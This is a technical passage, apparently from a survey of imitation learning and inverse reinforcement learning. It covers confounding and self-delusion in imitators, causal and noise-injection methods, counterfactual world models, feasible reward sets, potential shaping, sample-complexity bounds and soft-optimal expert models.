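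When the model itself has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always contained the prize in the training data, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model updates its beliefs about the hidden variable only from the consequences of its actions, not from the fact that it took them. This requires knowing the causal structure, in particular that the expert knew where the prize was before choosing.

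The same thing can happen when the expert covers every action. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine differs from run to run and isn't recorded. Pooled over many runs, each machine pays out on 55% of the expert's plays, but someone without the expert's knowledge would win only 35% of the time.

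If an imitator has a 20% belief that a machine is the best, then plays that machine and loses, its belief should fall to about 8%. If it treats its own choice as an expert's choice, its belief rises to 33% instead. Ortega and colleagues published sample runs of 20 rounds for a similar game. Two of the three imitators that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played it 19 times. All three imitators that treated their actions as interventions were playing the best machine by the end.

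In the slot-machine game, the same hidden variable causes both self-delusion and confounding in the observed data. Ortega and colleagues regard these as separate problems, and self-delusion does arise at a different time, when the model acts rather than when it learns.

The learner can avoid self-delusion in this game because the best machine stays the same throughout a run. If each run is long, the learner can count payouts within each run instead of pooling the runs, and it will find one machine that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. Vuorio and colleagues prove more generally that the demonstrations alone identify the policy that avoids self-delusion if the hidden variable is fixed within each run and every run contains every state-action pair infinitely often. If the expert's runs are less varied, the learner can explore the environment itself, learn how the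 hidden variable affects the dynamics, and use this to infer the variable's value in each expert run. This works only if the transitions that the expert encountered contain evidence of that value. Otherwise, the learner has to ask the expert what it would do in the situations that the imitator reaches.

Counting within runs wouldn't help with the doctor's records. Each patient arrives with a new severity and receives one decision, so no run contains both actions under the same hidden condition.

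### Imitating an expert who knows more

Causal imitation learning studies when a learner can match an expert's performance despite hidden confounders. Ruan and colleagues prove that if hidden variables may affect the action, the next state and the reward all at once, then for any data in which every action occurs, there is an environment that fits the data and in which every imitator does worse than the expert. When the confounding affects only the transitions or only the rewards, the data can bound them tightly enough to find a policy guaranteed to match the expert.

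A learner that also has a causal diagram, a graph of which variables influence which, can work out which recorded variables are safe to rely on. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze in the wind. The expert sees which way the robot's body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to turn when the compass points a certain way. When the wind changes, it walks into walls. A rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion identifies the compass as a misleading input, and the imitator does better without it.

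Earlier causal methods worked on short tasks but did poorly on long ones. Causal behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions from the safe variables alone, achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% when a humanoid robot had to walk for more than 1,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues combined the same choice of variables with newer algorithms that also learn from the imitator's own attempts, and reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Methods that ignored the confounding almost never succeeded. The researchers built the confounding into these simulations and gave the causal methods the correct diagram, so the results show how much correct causal knowledge helps, but not how to obtain it.

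Another approach is to assume a form for the hidden influence. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that hidden confounding generally makes the expert's policy unidentifiable, but proves that the policy is identifiable under certain assumptions, including that the confounder only adds noise to the action. Such methods can use an instrumental variable, a recorded quantity that shifts the state but is unrelated to the hidden noise. An earlier state can serve as the instrument if it predates the noise. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends the approach to confounders that persist over several actions, which require the learner to use states from further back.

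### Adding noise on purpose

Whoever collects the demonstrations can also create variation whose cause is known. Suppose the hospital lets a random number generator decide the treatment of 2% of patients and records which patients these are. Half of the patients it leaves untreated are severe, and the recovery rate among all those it leaves untreated is the correct 50%. The doctor's own decisions remain confounded, so the learner has to base its estimate on the randomised ones. Because these are rare, it has to wait for enough of them, and some severe patients go without treatment.

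In robotics, added noise also counters the exponential growth of an imitator's errors. In the pair of linear systems from Simchowitz and colleagues, a random push of 0.1 to $x_1$ would reveal the expert's response to $x_1$, which was missing from the ordinary demonstrations. The expert would play −0.14 in system 1 and 0.09 in system 2, leaving aside its response to $x_2$, which is the same in both.

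Zhang and colleagues, who proved the action-chunking result, also analyse this kind of noise. In their procedure, the robot executes the expert's command plus a random disturbance of size $\sigma$, but the record keeps the clean command as the action to copy. Half of the runs have noise and half have none. They prove that

$$J_{\text{run}} \le C\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{demo}}.$$

$J_{\text{run}}$ is the total squared gap between the imitator's run and the expert's, with each step's contribution capped. $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the imitator's squared error in predicting the expert's commands on the mixed data. $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ depends on the system but not on $H$. For a fixed $J_{\text{demo}}$, the bound grows linearly with $H$ instead of exponentially.

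The guarantee assumes that the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy all vary smoothly, that the system recovers from small pushes when the expert is in control, and that $\sigma$ is not too large. The noise and the imitator's mistakes both enter through the actions, so the noise provides the most data in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. It therefore doesn't have to move the system in every direction.

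Clean runs matter too, because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of experts that can be distinguished from one clean run but, with high probability, not from noisy runs if the action has many dimensions. Recording the clean commands also matters. In their tests on a simulated running robot, copying the noisy actions was disastrous, while copying the clean commands from noisy runs improved performance.

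Learning a world model also requires the executed action. If the record contains only the clean command, the recorded action is again a fixed function of the state, which hides the action's effect. The disturbance then looks like randomness in the environment.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measured the benefit of noisy expert demonstrations for world models. They retrained the part of an existing model that predicts dynamics, using 100,000 interactions from expert runs with or without noise. They then nudged the actions in a simulator and compared the change each model predicted with the simulated one. The model trained with noise was about 16% more accurate on a cube-pushing task and 48% more accurate on a peg-insertion task. The two models predicted the state about equally well on ordinary runs, so a standard accuracy test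 would have missed the difference. A third model, trained on data spread evenly over the workspace, did worst on both measures. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that 100,000 interactions were too few to cover the workspace, which is a reason to add noise around the expert's path instead of exploring everywhere.

The evidence for imitation is more mixed outside the theorem's assumptions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noise with a scripted expert whose actions depended on more than the current state. Performance improved at some noise settings, but there was no clear sign that the robots could manage with shorter sequences of pre-planned actions. According to the paper, this was not a clean test, because the noise also made it harder to tell what the expert was trying to do.

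### Two actions on one occasion

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts questions about actions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Randomised actions let a learner go beyond seeing and answer questions about doing. But no amount of variation in the actions lets it answer questions about imagining, which include individual counterfactuals.

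A hidden fair coin gives a simpler example than the unreliable door. In one model, actions $a$ and $b$ both succeed on heads. In another, $a$ succeeds on heads and $b$ succeeds on tails. Each action succeeds half the time in both models, but if $a$ has just failed, $b$ would have failed too under the first model and succeeded under the second. Switching from $a$ to $b$ never turns a success into a failure in the first model, but it does on half of all flips in the second.

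*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this ambiguity affects learned world models in general, including generative models that fit the data perfectly. Such a model can draw hidden noise $u$ and turn it into an outcome $f_a(u)$ for each action $a$. The paper shows that we can relabel the noise separately for each action, in any way that preserves its distribution, without changing any prediction about observable data. For example, swapping heads and tails for $b$ alone turns the first coin model into the second. This swap changes the counterfactual answer we get when we infer $u$ from what happened and feed the same $u$ into $f_b$, so the data cannot favour one answer over the other.

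An answer therefore needs an assumption about how the same hidden disturbance affects the outcomes of different actions. One option is to assume that it shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the action, as a steady current shifts a boat's position whatever its heading. The counterfactual outcome is then the observed outcome, plus the model's average prediction for the alternative action, minus its average prediction for the action taken. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that this is approximately right over short time steps when the action and the disturbance act as separate smooth forces. In four simulated physical systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it.

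Applied to the coins, the same rule predicts that $b$ would have had the same result as $a$, because each succeeds half the time. This prediction is always right in the first model and always wrong in the second. Records with one action per occasion cannot confirm the assumption, so support for it must come from knowledge of the mechanism or from a simulator that can replay the same occasion with a different action.

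## Which rewards explain a deterministic expert?

A reward explains a deterministic expert if the expert's action is optimal under it in every state. The set of all such rewards, called the feasible reward set, has as many dimensions as the space of rewards.

To compute this set, the learner has to know the dynamics of every action, since checking that the expert's actions are optimal requires comparing them with the actions the expert didn't take. This is a strong assumption because the demonstrations don't show the effects of those other actions. The learner would have to get this knowledge from a simulator or separate experiments.

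### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with rewards $R(s)$ that depend only on the state. We can relabel the actions in each state so that the expert always takes $a_1$. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ holds the probabilities $T(\cdot|s,a_1)$, and let $P_a$ be the corresponding matrix for another action $a$. The expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

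The agent collects $R(s)$ whatever it does in $s$, so actions differ only in the value of the states they lead to. The expert is therefore optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state, for every other action. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The inverse matrix turns rewards into values. Its entry for states $s$ and $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ when the expert starts in $s$. Multiplying these values by $P_{a_1}-P_a$ then gives the difference in the average value of the next state between actions $a_1$ and $a$.

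In the house, the expert's action always leads to room 1 and the other action always leads to room 2, so

$$P_{a_1}-P_a = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-0.5P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying these out gives the same inequality in both rooms, $R(1) - R(2) \ge 0$. The expert's behaviour therefore shows only that room 1 is at least as good as room 2. Rewards of (1, 0), (100, 99) and (−5, −6) all satisfy the inequality.

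The reward (0, 0) also satisfies the condition. Setting $R=0$ makes both sides zero, so this reward satisfies it for every expert in every environment, as does any other constant reward.

To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell's margin rule maximises the total gap between the expert's action and the best alternative:

$$\max_R \sum_s \Big[Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a\neq a_1}Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The rewards need a bound, because doubling a reward doubles its margin. A linear program can then find the answer efficiently. In the house, the margin is $0.5(R(1)-R(2))$ in each room. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the rule selects (1, 0), which happens to be the reward we gave the expert. If they can go down to −1, it selects (1, −1). Under the same bounds, it would select the same rewards even if the true reward were (1, 0.9). The rule excludes useless answers, but the bound, rather than the expert's behavior,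 determines the size of the preference.

### The full feasible set

When rewards can also depend on the action, *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) gives an explicit formula for every feasible reward.

Let $\zeta(s,a) = V(s) - Q(s,a)$ be the slack of an action, meaning how much the expert would lose by taking $a$ once and then returning to its usual policy. If the expert is optimal, the slack is zero for the action it takes and zero or more for the others. Since $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s')$, we can solve for the reward:

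$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

Conversely, any values of $V$ and any non-negative slacks $\zeta$ that are zero for the expert's actions give a feasible reward through the formula. With this reward, the sum $r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s')$ equals $V(s) - \zeta(s,a)$. Its maximum over actions is $V(s)$, which the expert's action attains. So $V$ solves the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the expert's actions are optimal. Every feasible reward comes from exactly one choice of $V$ and $\zeta$.

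With $n$ states and $k$ actions, we can choose $n$ values and $n(k-1)$ slacks, for a total of $nk$ free numbers, as many as there are entries in the reward table. Demonstrations from a deterministic expert therefore don't reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards, whereas those from a soft-optimal expert reduce it to $n$.

The demonstrations still rule out some rewards, because the slacks cannot be negative. Each deterministic policy has its own feasible set, and these sets cover the space of rewards because every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. They overlap only where two actions tie. The house has four deterministic policies, so the learner can infer from the demonstrations which of four regions contains the reward, but not where in that region it lies.

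### Five rewards for the same expert

In the house, let $\zeta_1$ be the slack for leaving room 1 and $\zeta_2$ the slack for staying in room 2. With $V=(2,1)$ and a discount factor of 0.5, the formula gives

- $r(1,\text{stay}) = 2 - 0.5\times 2 = 1$
- $r(1,\text{switch}) = 2 - 0.5\times 1 - \zeta_1 = 1.5 - \zeta_1$
- $r(2,\text{switch}) = 1 - 0.5\times 2 = 0$
- $r(2,\text{stay}) = 1 - 0.5\times 1 - \zeta_2 = 0.5 - \zeta_2$.

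Setting both slacks to 0.5 recovers the original reward of 1 for each step in room 1. With $V=(0,0)$, the expert's actions have reward 0 and the other actions have rewards $-\zeta_1$ and $-\zeta_2$.

| V(1), V(2) | ζ₁, ζ₂ | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 | Leave 2 | Stay in 2 | What the expert would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | To be in room 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing in particular, as all actions tie |
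| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing at all |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | To avoid two of the four moves |
| −2, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | To collect 1 for entering room 1, then avoid the cost of leaving |

In the last row, the expert loses 1 on every step it spends in room 1. It goes there for the entry reward and stays because it would lose 3 by leaving. An observer would see the same behaviour from an expert that gets a positive reward for each step in the room.

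Two of these rewards have zero slack and make every policy optimal. We can exclude them by requiring the slack of every untaken action to be strictly positive, which makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. But this excludes only the boundary of the set, so a slack of 0.001 is still allowed, even though the resulting reward is almost zero everywhere.

State-only rewards are the subset in which each slack equals how much lower the expected next-state value is under the untaken action than under the expert's, after discounting. Requiring these slacks to be non-negative gives Ng and Russell's condition again.

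### Potential shaping

Some differences between feasible rewards make no difference to optimal behaviour in any environment. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied what happens when we pick a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over the first $H$ steps of a run, the discounted additions sum to

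$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0).$$

This sum telescopes because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. As $H$ grows, $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's value from $s_0$ changes by the same amount and the best policy remains optimal.

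For example, let $\Phi=(2,1)$ and start in room 2. An agent that switches to room 1 and stays there has $0.5\times2-1=0$ added to its reward on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a discounted total of −1. An agent that stays in room 2 has −0.5 added on every step, which also totals −1.

In the feasible-set formula, shaping replaces $V$ by $V-\Phi$ and leaves the slacks unchanged. Choosing $\Phi=V$ makes all the values zero and reduces the reward to $-\zeta$. The reward for being in room 1 then becomes a penalty of 0.5 for leaving room 1 or staying in room 2. We therefore cannot tell from an optimal expert's choices in this house whether it wants to be in room 1 or dislikes those two moves.

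The guarantee covers every environment only if the added term still depends on the next state. If we average over next states to get a table $r(s,a)$, that table is equivalent to the original reward only under the dynamics we used for the average. If "stay" and "switch" then swapped effects, the penalty table would lead an agent to room 2, as the action-based reward does in the earlier example.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number may change which policies are optimal. In a fixed environment, many more transformations leave the optimal policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues note that shaping does not produce all the rewards that fit a given policy under fixed dynamics, and Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of transformations that preserve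 optimal policies in a given task.

The feasible set contains these additional rewards because the slacks are free to vary. Multiplying $V$ and $\zeta$ by 100 gives a reward with the same optimal policy, so the learner can't tell whether room 1 is worth 1 or 100 per step. It also can't compare untaken actions with each other, because the slack of one can grow while the others stay fixed. Metelli and colleagues noted in 2021 that we can conclude that the expert's action is optimal, but can't judge how much worse the others are. The slack is the smallest one-off payment that would make the expert willing to take the other action once. The demonstrations are consistent with a payment of either 0.01 or 1,000 for leaving room 1.

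### Estimating the set from samples

In practice, the learner has to estimate the dynamics, so its feasible set is an estimate too. Research on this problem usually measures the error of the whole set. Every reward in the true feasible set should be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) compares the first requirement to recall and the second to precision. Without the precision requirement, a learner could succeed by returning every possible reward.

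The formula shows how errors in the dynamics affect the reward. Keep $V$ and $\zeta$ fixed and replace the true dynamics with the estimate $\hat T$. The reward for each action then changes by

$$\gamma\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'|s,a)-\hat T(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|.$$

For example, if the learner estimates that leaving room 1 works only 95% of the time, then with $V=(2,1)$ its reward for leaving is off by $0.5\times0.05\times(2-1)=0.025$. Errors about the expert's policy are easier to remove, because observing a deterministic expert once in a state reveals its action there. Nearly all the samples therefore go towards learning the dynamics.

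In 2021, Metelli and colleagues published what they believe is the first bound on the number of samples IRL needs. They assumed a generative model, in which the learner can pick any state and action and see a random next state, along with the expert's action in the state it picked. Their bound concerned how well a reward would perform in a second environment with known dynamics. It required every reward that was feasible in the original environment to be feasible in the second one too, which is demanding because so many rewards are feasible in the original.

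Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined how hard it is to estimate the whole set with a generative model. They considered tasks of $H$ steps without discounting, in which the dynamics can change from step to step and rewards lie between −1 and 1. To achieve error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, any algorithm needs on the order of

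$$\frac{H^3nk}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\log(1/\delta)+n\big)$$

samples in the worst case. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

The factor $k$ arises because untaken actions matter as much as the expert's own. The proof uses a state in which every action leads to a good or bad outcome with equal probability, except for one untaken action that reaches the good outcome slightly more often. A reward that favours the good outcome must penalise this action enough to keep the expert optimal, so the learner has to find out which action it is. The additional $n$ arises because the set includes rewards for every possible $V$, so the learner has to estimate each whole row of transition probabilities rather than just the average of one value function.

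Even small problems can require many samples. The 2023 lower bound implies that some environment with 25 states, four actions, 20 steps and dynamics that don't change over time requires more than 50,000 samples to keep the reward error within 0.1 with about 97% confidence.

Restricting the rewards can make estimation harder. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state 51% of the time and the alternative does so 50% of the time, but the learner estimates the 51% as 49%. If rewards can depend only on the state, the true set requires the good state to have at least the reward of the bad one, while the estimated set requires the opposite. A true reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one is then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set. If rewards can also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for the expert's action offsets the estimation error. Metelli and colleagues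 found that small estimation errors can also cause large reward errors when the reward must be the same at every time step, and when the expert's action must be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin. With more data, the learner would eventually find that the true chance is above 50%, but no fixed number of samples is enough for every such environment.

### Exploring without a generative model

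A robot usually can't place itself directly in an arbitrary state, so Lindner and colleagues studied a learner that starts from a fixed state and must act to reach the others, observing the expert's recommended action along the way. Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an estimate of how uncertain the reward is for each state and action. It then chooses the exploration policy that should most reduce uncertainty about policies that might still be optimal.

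In the worst case, AceIRL needs on the order of $H^5nk/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the same rate that Lindner and colleagues derive for uniform sampling with a generative model. It can need fewer when the expert's action is clearly better than the alternatives. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the loss from planning with the inferred reward. An error in the reward at every step can add up to a loss about $H$ times as large, so we can't directly compare the powers of $H$ in the 2022 and 2023 results.

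In simulations, Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring a measure of lost performance below 0.4. In an environment with four long paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples, random exploration about 17,800, and a simpler version of AceIRL that always headed for the most uncertain states about 24,200. Uniform sampling with a generative model needed only 1,900, so the other methods needed most of their samples because they had to travel to the informative states. In three smaller environments, AceIRL was little or no better than random exploration.

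### Learning from a fixed record

The learner often can't collect more data. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues assume two sets of recorded runs, one from the deterministic expert and one from another policy that sometimes tries other actions. They first relax the definition of feasibility so that the expert has to be optimal only in the states it reaches. For instance, if all the runs start in room 1, a reward of 1 for staying in either room is feasible. Under this reward, switching out of room 2 is worse than staying there, but the expert never reaches room 2.

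Even this set is impossible to learn if some relevant action is missing from both sets of runs. Lazzati and colleagues instead estimate an inner set of the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the data, and an outer set of those that do so in at least one. They prove that no learner could get tighter bounds on the feasible set from such data.

In the earlier example, nobody has ever stayed in room 2, each step in room 1 gives a reward of 1, and leaving room 2 gives 0. Suppose we know that the house has only two rooms and what happens when someone leaves room 1. A reward of 0 for staying in room 2 is in the inner set. A reward of 0.25 is only in the outer set, because whether the expert is optimal depends on where staying leads. We can reject a reward of 0.75, because the expert is not optimal under any possible outcome of staying.

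With limited data, the boundaries between these groups are uncertain. The PIRLO algorithm shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one to allow for sampling error, so that with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it to check rewards from other IRL methods, and tried this on highway driving data with human-interpretable rewards.

The number of expert runs does not depend on the desired accuracy, because the learner only needs to see each state the expert reaches. Accuracy depends on the number of exploratory runs. Without PIRLO's safety margin, that number grows as $H^3Z/\varepsilon^2$, times a factor that depends on the number of states and the confidence level. $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that can occur in those runs. The safety margin adds a term proportional to $H^6/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$,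 where $\rho$ is the lowest probability with which the exploratory policy visits any of the expert's combinations. Lazzati and colleagues did not prove a lower bound, so better algorithms may exist.

Zhao and colleagues took a different offline approach in 2023. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) explains that they describe each reward by its value function and the advantages of its actions, which are the slacks with the sign reversed. According to Lazzati and colleagues, when the data are incomplete, this method gives rewards that make the expert nearly optimal only if the policy that generated the data is close enough to the expert's.

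### Adding imperfect demonstrators

Everything so far relies on one optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect experts and assumes that each one's level of suboptimality is known. Each expert's demonstrations give a linear constraint on the reward, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

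A poor demonstrator can supply information that an optimal one can't. Suppose rewards in the house again depend only on the state, and a second person starts in room 2 and stays there forever. Their plan is worth $2R(2)$, while switching to room 1 and staying there is worth $R(1)+R(2)$. If we know that their plan is worth at most 0.3 less than the best one, then $R(1)-R(2)\le0.3$. The optimal expert showed only that this difference was at least zero, so the second person adds an upper limit.

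Kim and colleagues prove that adding data never enlarges the feasible set, and they identify exactly when a new demonstrator shrinks it. They also show that the learner can approximately recover the optimal expert's feasible set without seeing any near-optimal behaviour, if the demonstrators cover enough of the environment. However, the upper limit in the house came from the figure of 0.3, which the learner could not have inferred from the second person's behaviour alone.

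## Which rewards explain a stochastic expert?

If a stochastic expert is soft-optimal, the learner can infer from how often it takes each action how much worse that action is than the alternatives. A deterministic expert's choices did not determine these gaps, so leaving room 1 could have been worse than staying by 0.01 or by 1,000. The stochastic expert leaves room 1 on 20% of its visits, so under the soft-optimal model leaving is worse than staying by 1.39 times the noise level $\lambda$. Once the learner knows the gaps, only the value of being in each state remains undetermined, which is one number per state.

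The learner still needs to know the dynamics, but this assumption is milder than before because the expert tries every action, so the demonstrations show where each action leads.

### Choosing with a bonus for randomness

In the entropy model, the expert receives a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, $H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when all $k$ actions are equally likely. The expert maximises

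$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Let $V(s)$ be the highest value this sum can have from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s')$ as before. In state $s$, the expert picks the probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a|s)Q(s,a) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s))$. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

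$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a|s) - \lambda - \eta = 0,$$

where $\eta$ is a multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are the same for every action, $\pi(a|s)$ must be proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Substituting this back into the quantity the expert maximises gives its value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda).$$

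Together with the definition of $Q$, the formula for $V$ is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoothed version, which lies between the largest $Q$ and the largest $Q$ plus $\lambda\log k$. It also has exactly one solution. The two formulas combine into an identity that the rest of the theory relies on:

$$\lambda\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

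For example, suppose each step earns a reward of 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, and $\lambda=1$. The solution is $V(1)\approx2.95$ and $V(2)\approx1.95$, so after discounting, reaching room 1 is worth 0.5 more than reaching room 2. The expert therefore heads for room 1 about 62% of the time, whichever room it is in. With $\lambda=0.1$ it does so 99.3% of the time, and as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero its behavior approaches that of the deterministic expert.

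### Choosing with private preferences

In dynamic discrete choice, the expert never randomises. At each step, action $a$ gives it $R(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is its private preference shock, and it takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail. Rust applied this model in 1987 to decisions about when to replace bus engines.

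The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the largest of several Gumbel variables is also Gumbel. Take $\lambda=1$, and leave out for now the constant that centres the shocks on zero. Then $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{Q(s,a)-x})$. Multiplying over the actions, the chance that all of them are below $x$ is $\exp(-Se^{-x})$, where $S=\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. To find the chance that $a$ is the best action, we multiply the density of its total at $x$ by the chance that every other total is lower, and integrate:

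$$\Pr(a\text{ is best}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{Q(s,a)-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})\,dx = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{S}.$$

This is the softmax formula again. The mean of the largest total is $\log S$ plus a constant of about 0.577, which disappears when the shocks have mean zero. The expected value of a state is then $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, as in the entropy model, so both models have the same soft Bellman equation and the same policy.

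Kang (2026) gives both derivations in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and proves that the two models produce the same distribution over recorded states and actions when they have the same reward and discount factor and matching noise scales, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This holds even if the shocks have a nonzero mean, because that shifts every $Q$ by the same amount and leaves the choices unchanged.

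The two models do differ in what they imply about the expert's interests. In room 1, the entropy of the stochastic expert's choice is 0.50. In the entropy model, this is a benefit of being random, so the expert would lose nothing if a machine drew its actions for it with the same probabilities. In the shock model, 0.50 is the expert's average benefit from following its own passing preferences, so it would lose 0.50 on every step in room 1 if the machine ignored them. Rawat and Rust note that when the expert chooses an action, the shock for that action averages $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. When this expert leaves room 1, its shock in favour of leaving averages 1.61.

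Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention a 2015 alternative by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options before choosing. This also leads to softmax choices, but only for a single decision rather than a sequence.

### One reward for every value function

Suppose the learner knows the policy, the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and every action has positive probability in every state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward under which the policy is soft-optimal and has value $v$:

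$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

For a given value function $v$, at most one reward $f$ makes the policy $\pi$ soft-optimal. If $\pi$ is soft-optimal for $f$ with value $v$, then $\lambda\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a)-v(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is $f(s,a)$ plus the discounted average of $v$ over next states. Solving for $f$ gives $f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state.

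We also have to check that the formula works for any $v$, including one chosen arbitrarily. Let $V$ be the true soft value under the reward $f$, and let $g(s) = (V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be the scaled difference from the $v$ we chose. Substituting $f$ into the soft Bellman equation and cancelling $v(s)$ gives

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

In the state where $g$ takes its smallest value $m$, the right-hand side is an average of numbers that are all at least $e^{\gamma m}$, so $m\ge\gamma m$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, $m$ cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where $g$ is largest shows that its largest value cannot be positive. So $g$ is zero everywhere, which means $V=v$. Then $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$, and the softmax formula returns the original policy $\pi$.

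Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. An environment with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ rewards. The policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $nk-n(k-1)=n$ free numbers, the values $v(s)$. The house has 4 rewards and 2 free numbers, and a grid of 25 squares with four moves has 100 rewards and 25 free numbers.

The deterministic expert's feasible rewards have the same formula, with $-\zeta(s,a)$ in place of $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. The slack $\zeta(s,a)$ of an untaken action was unknown in that case, but here the learner can measure $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. This quantity is positive even for the expert's favourite action (0.22 for staying in room 1 when $\lambda=1$), because the soft value includes the benefit of the noise, which makes it higher than every $Q$.

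Changing $v$ amounts to potential shaping, averaged over next states. For a soft-optimal expert with known $\lambda$, shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward, whereas for a deterministic expert there were others.

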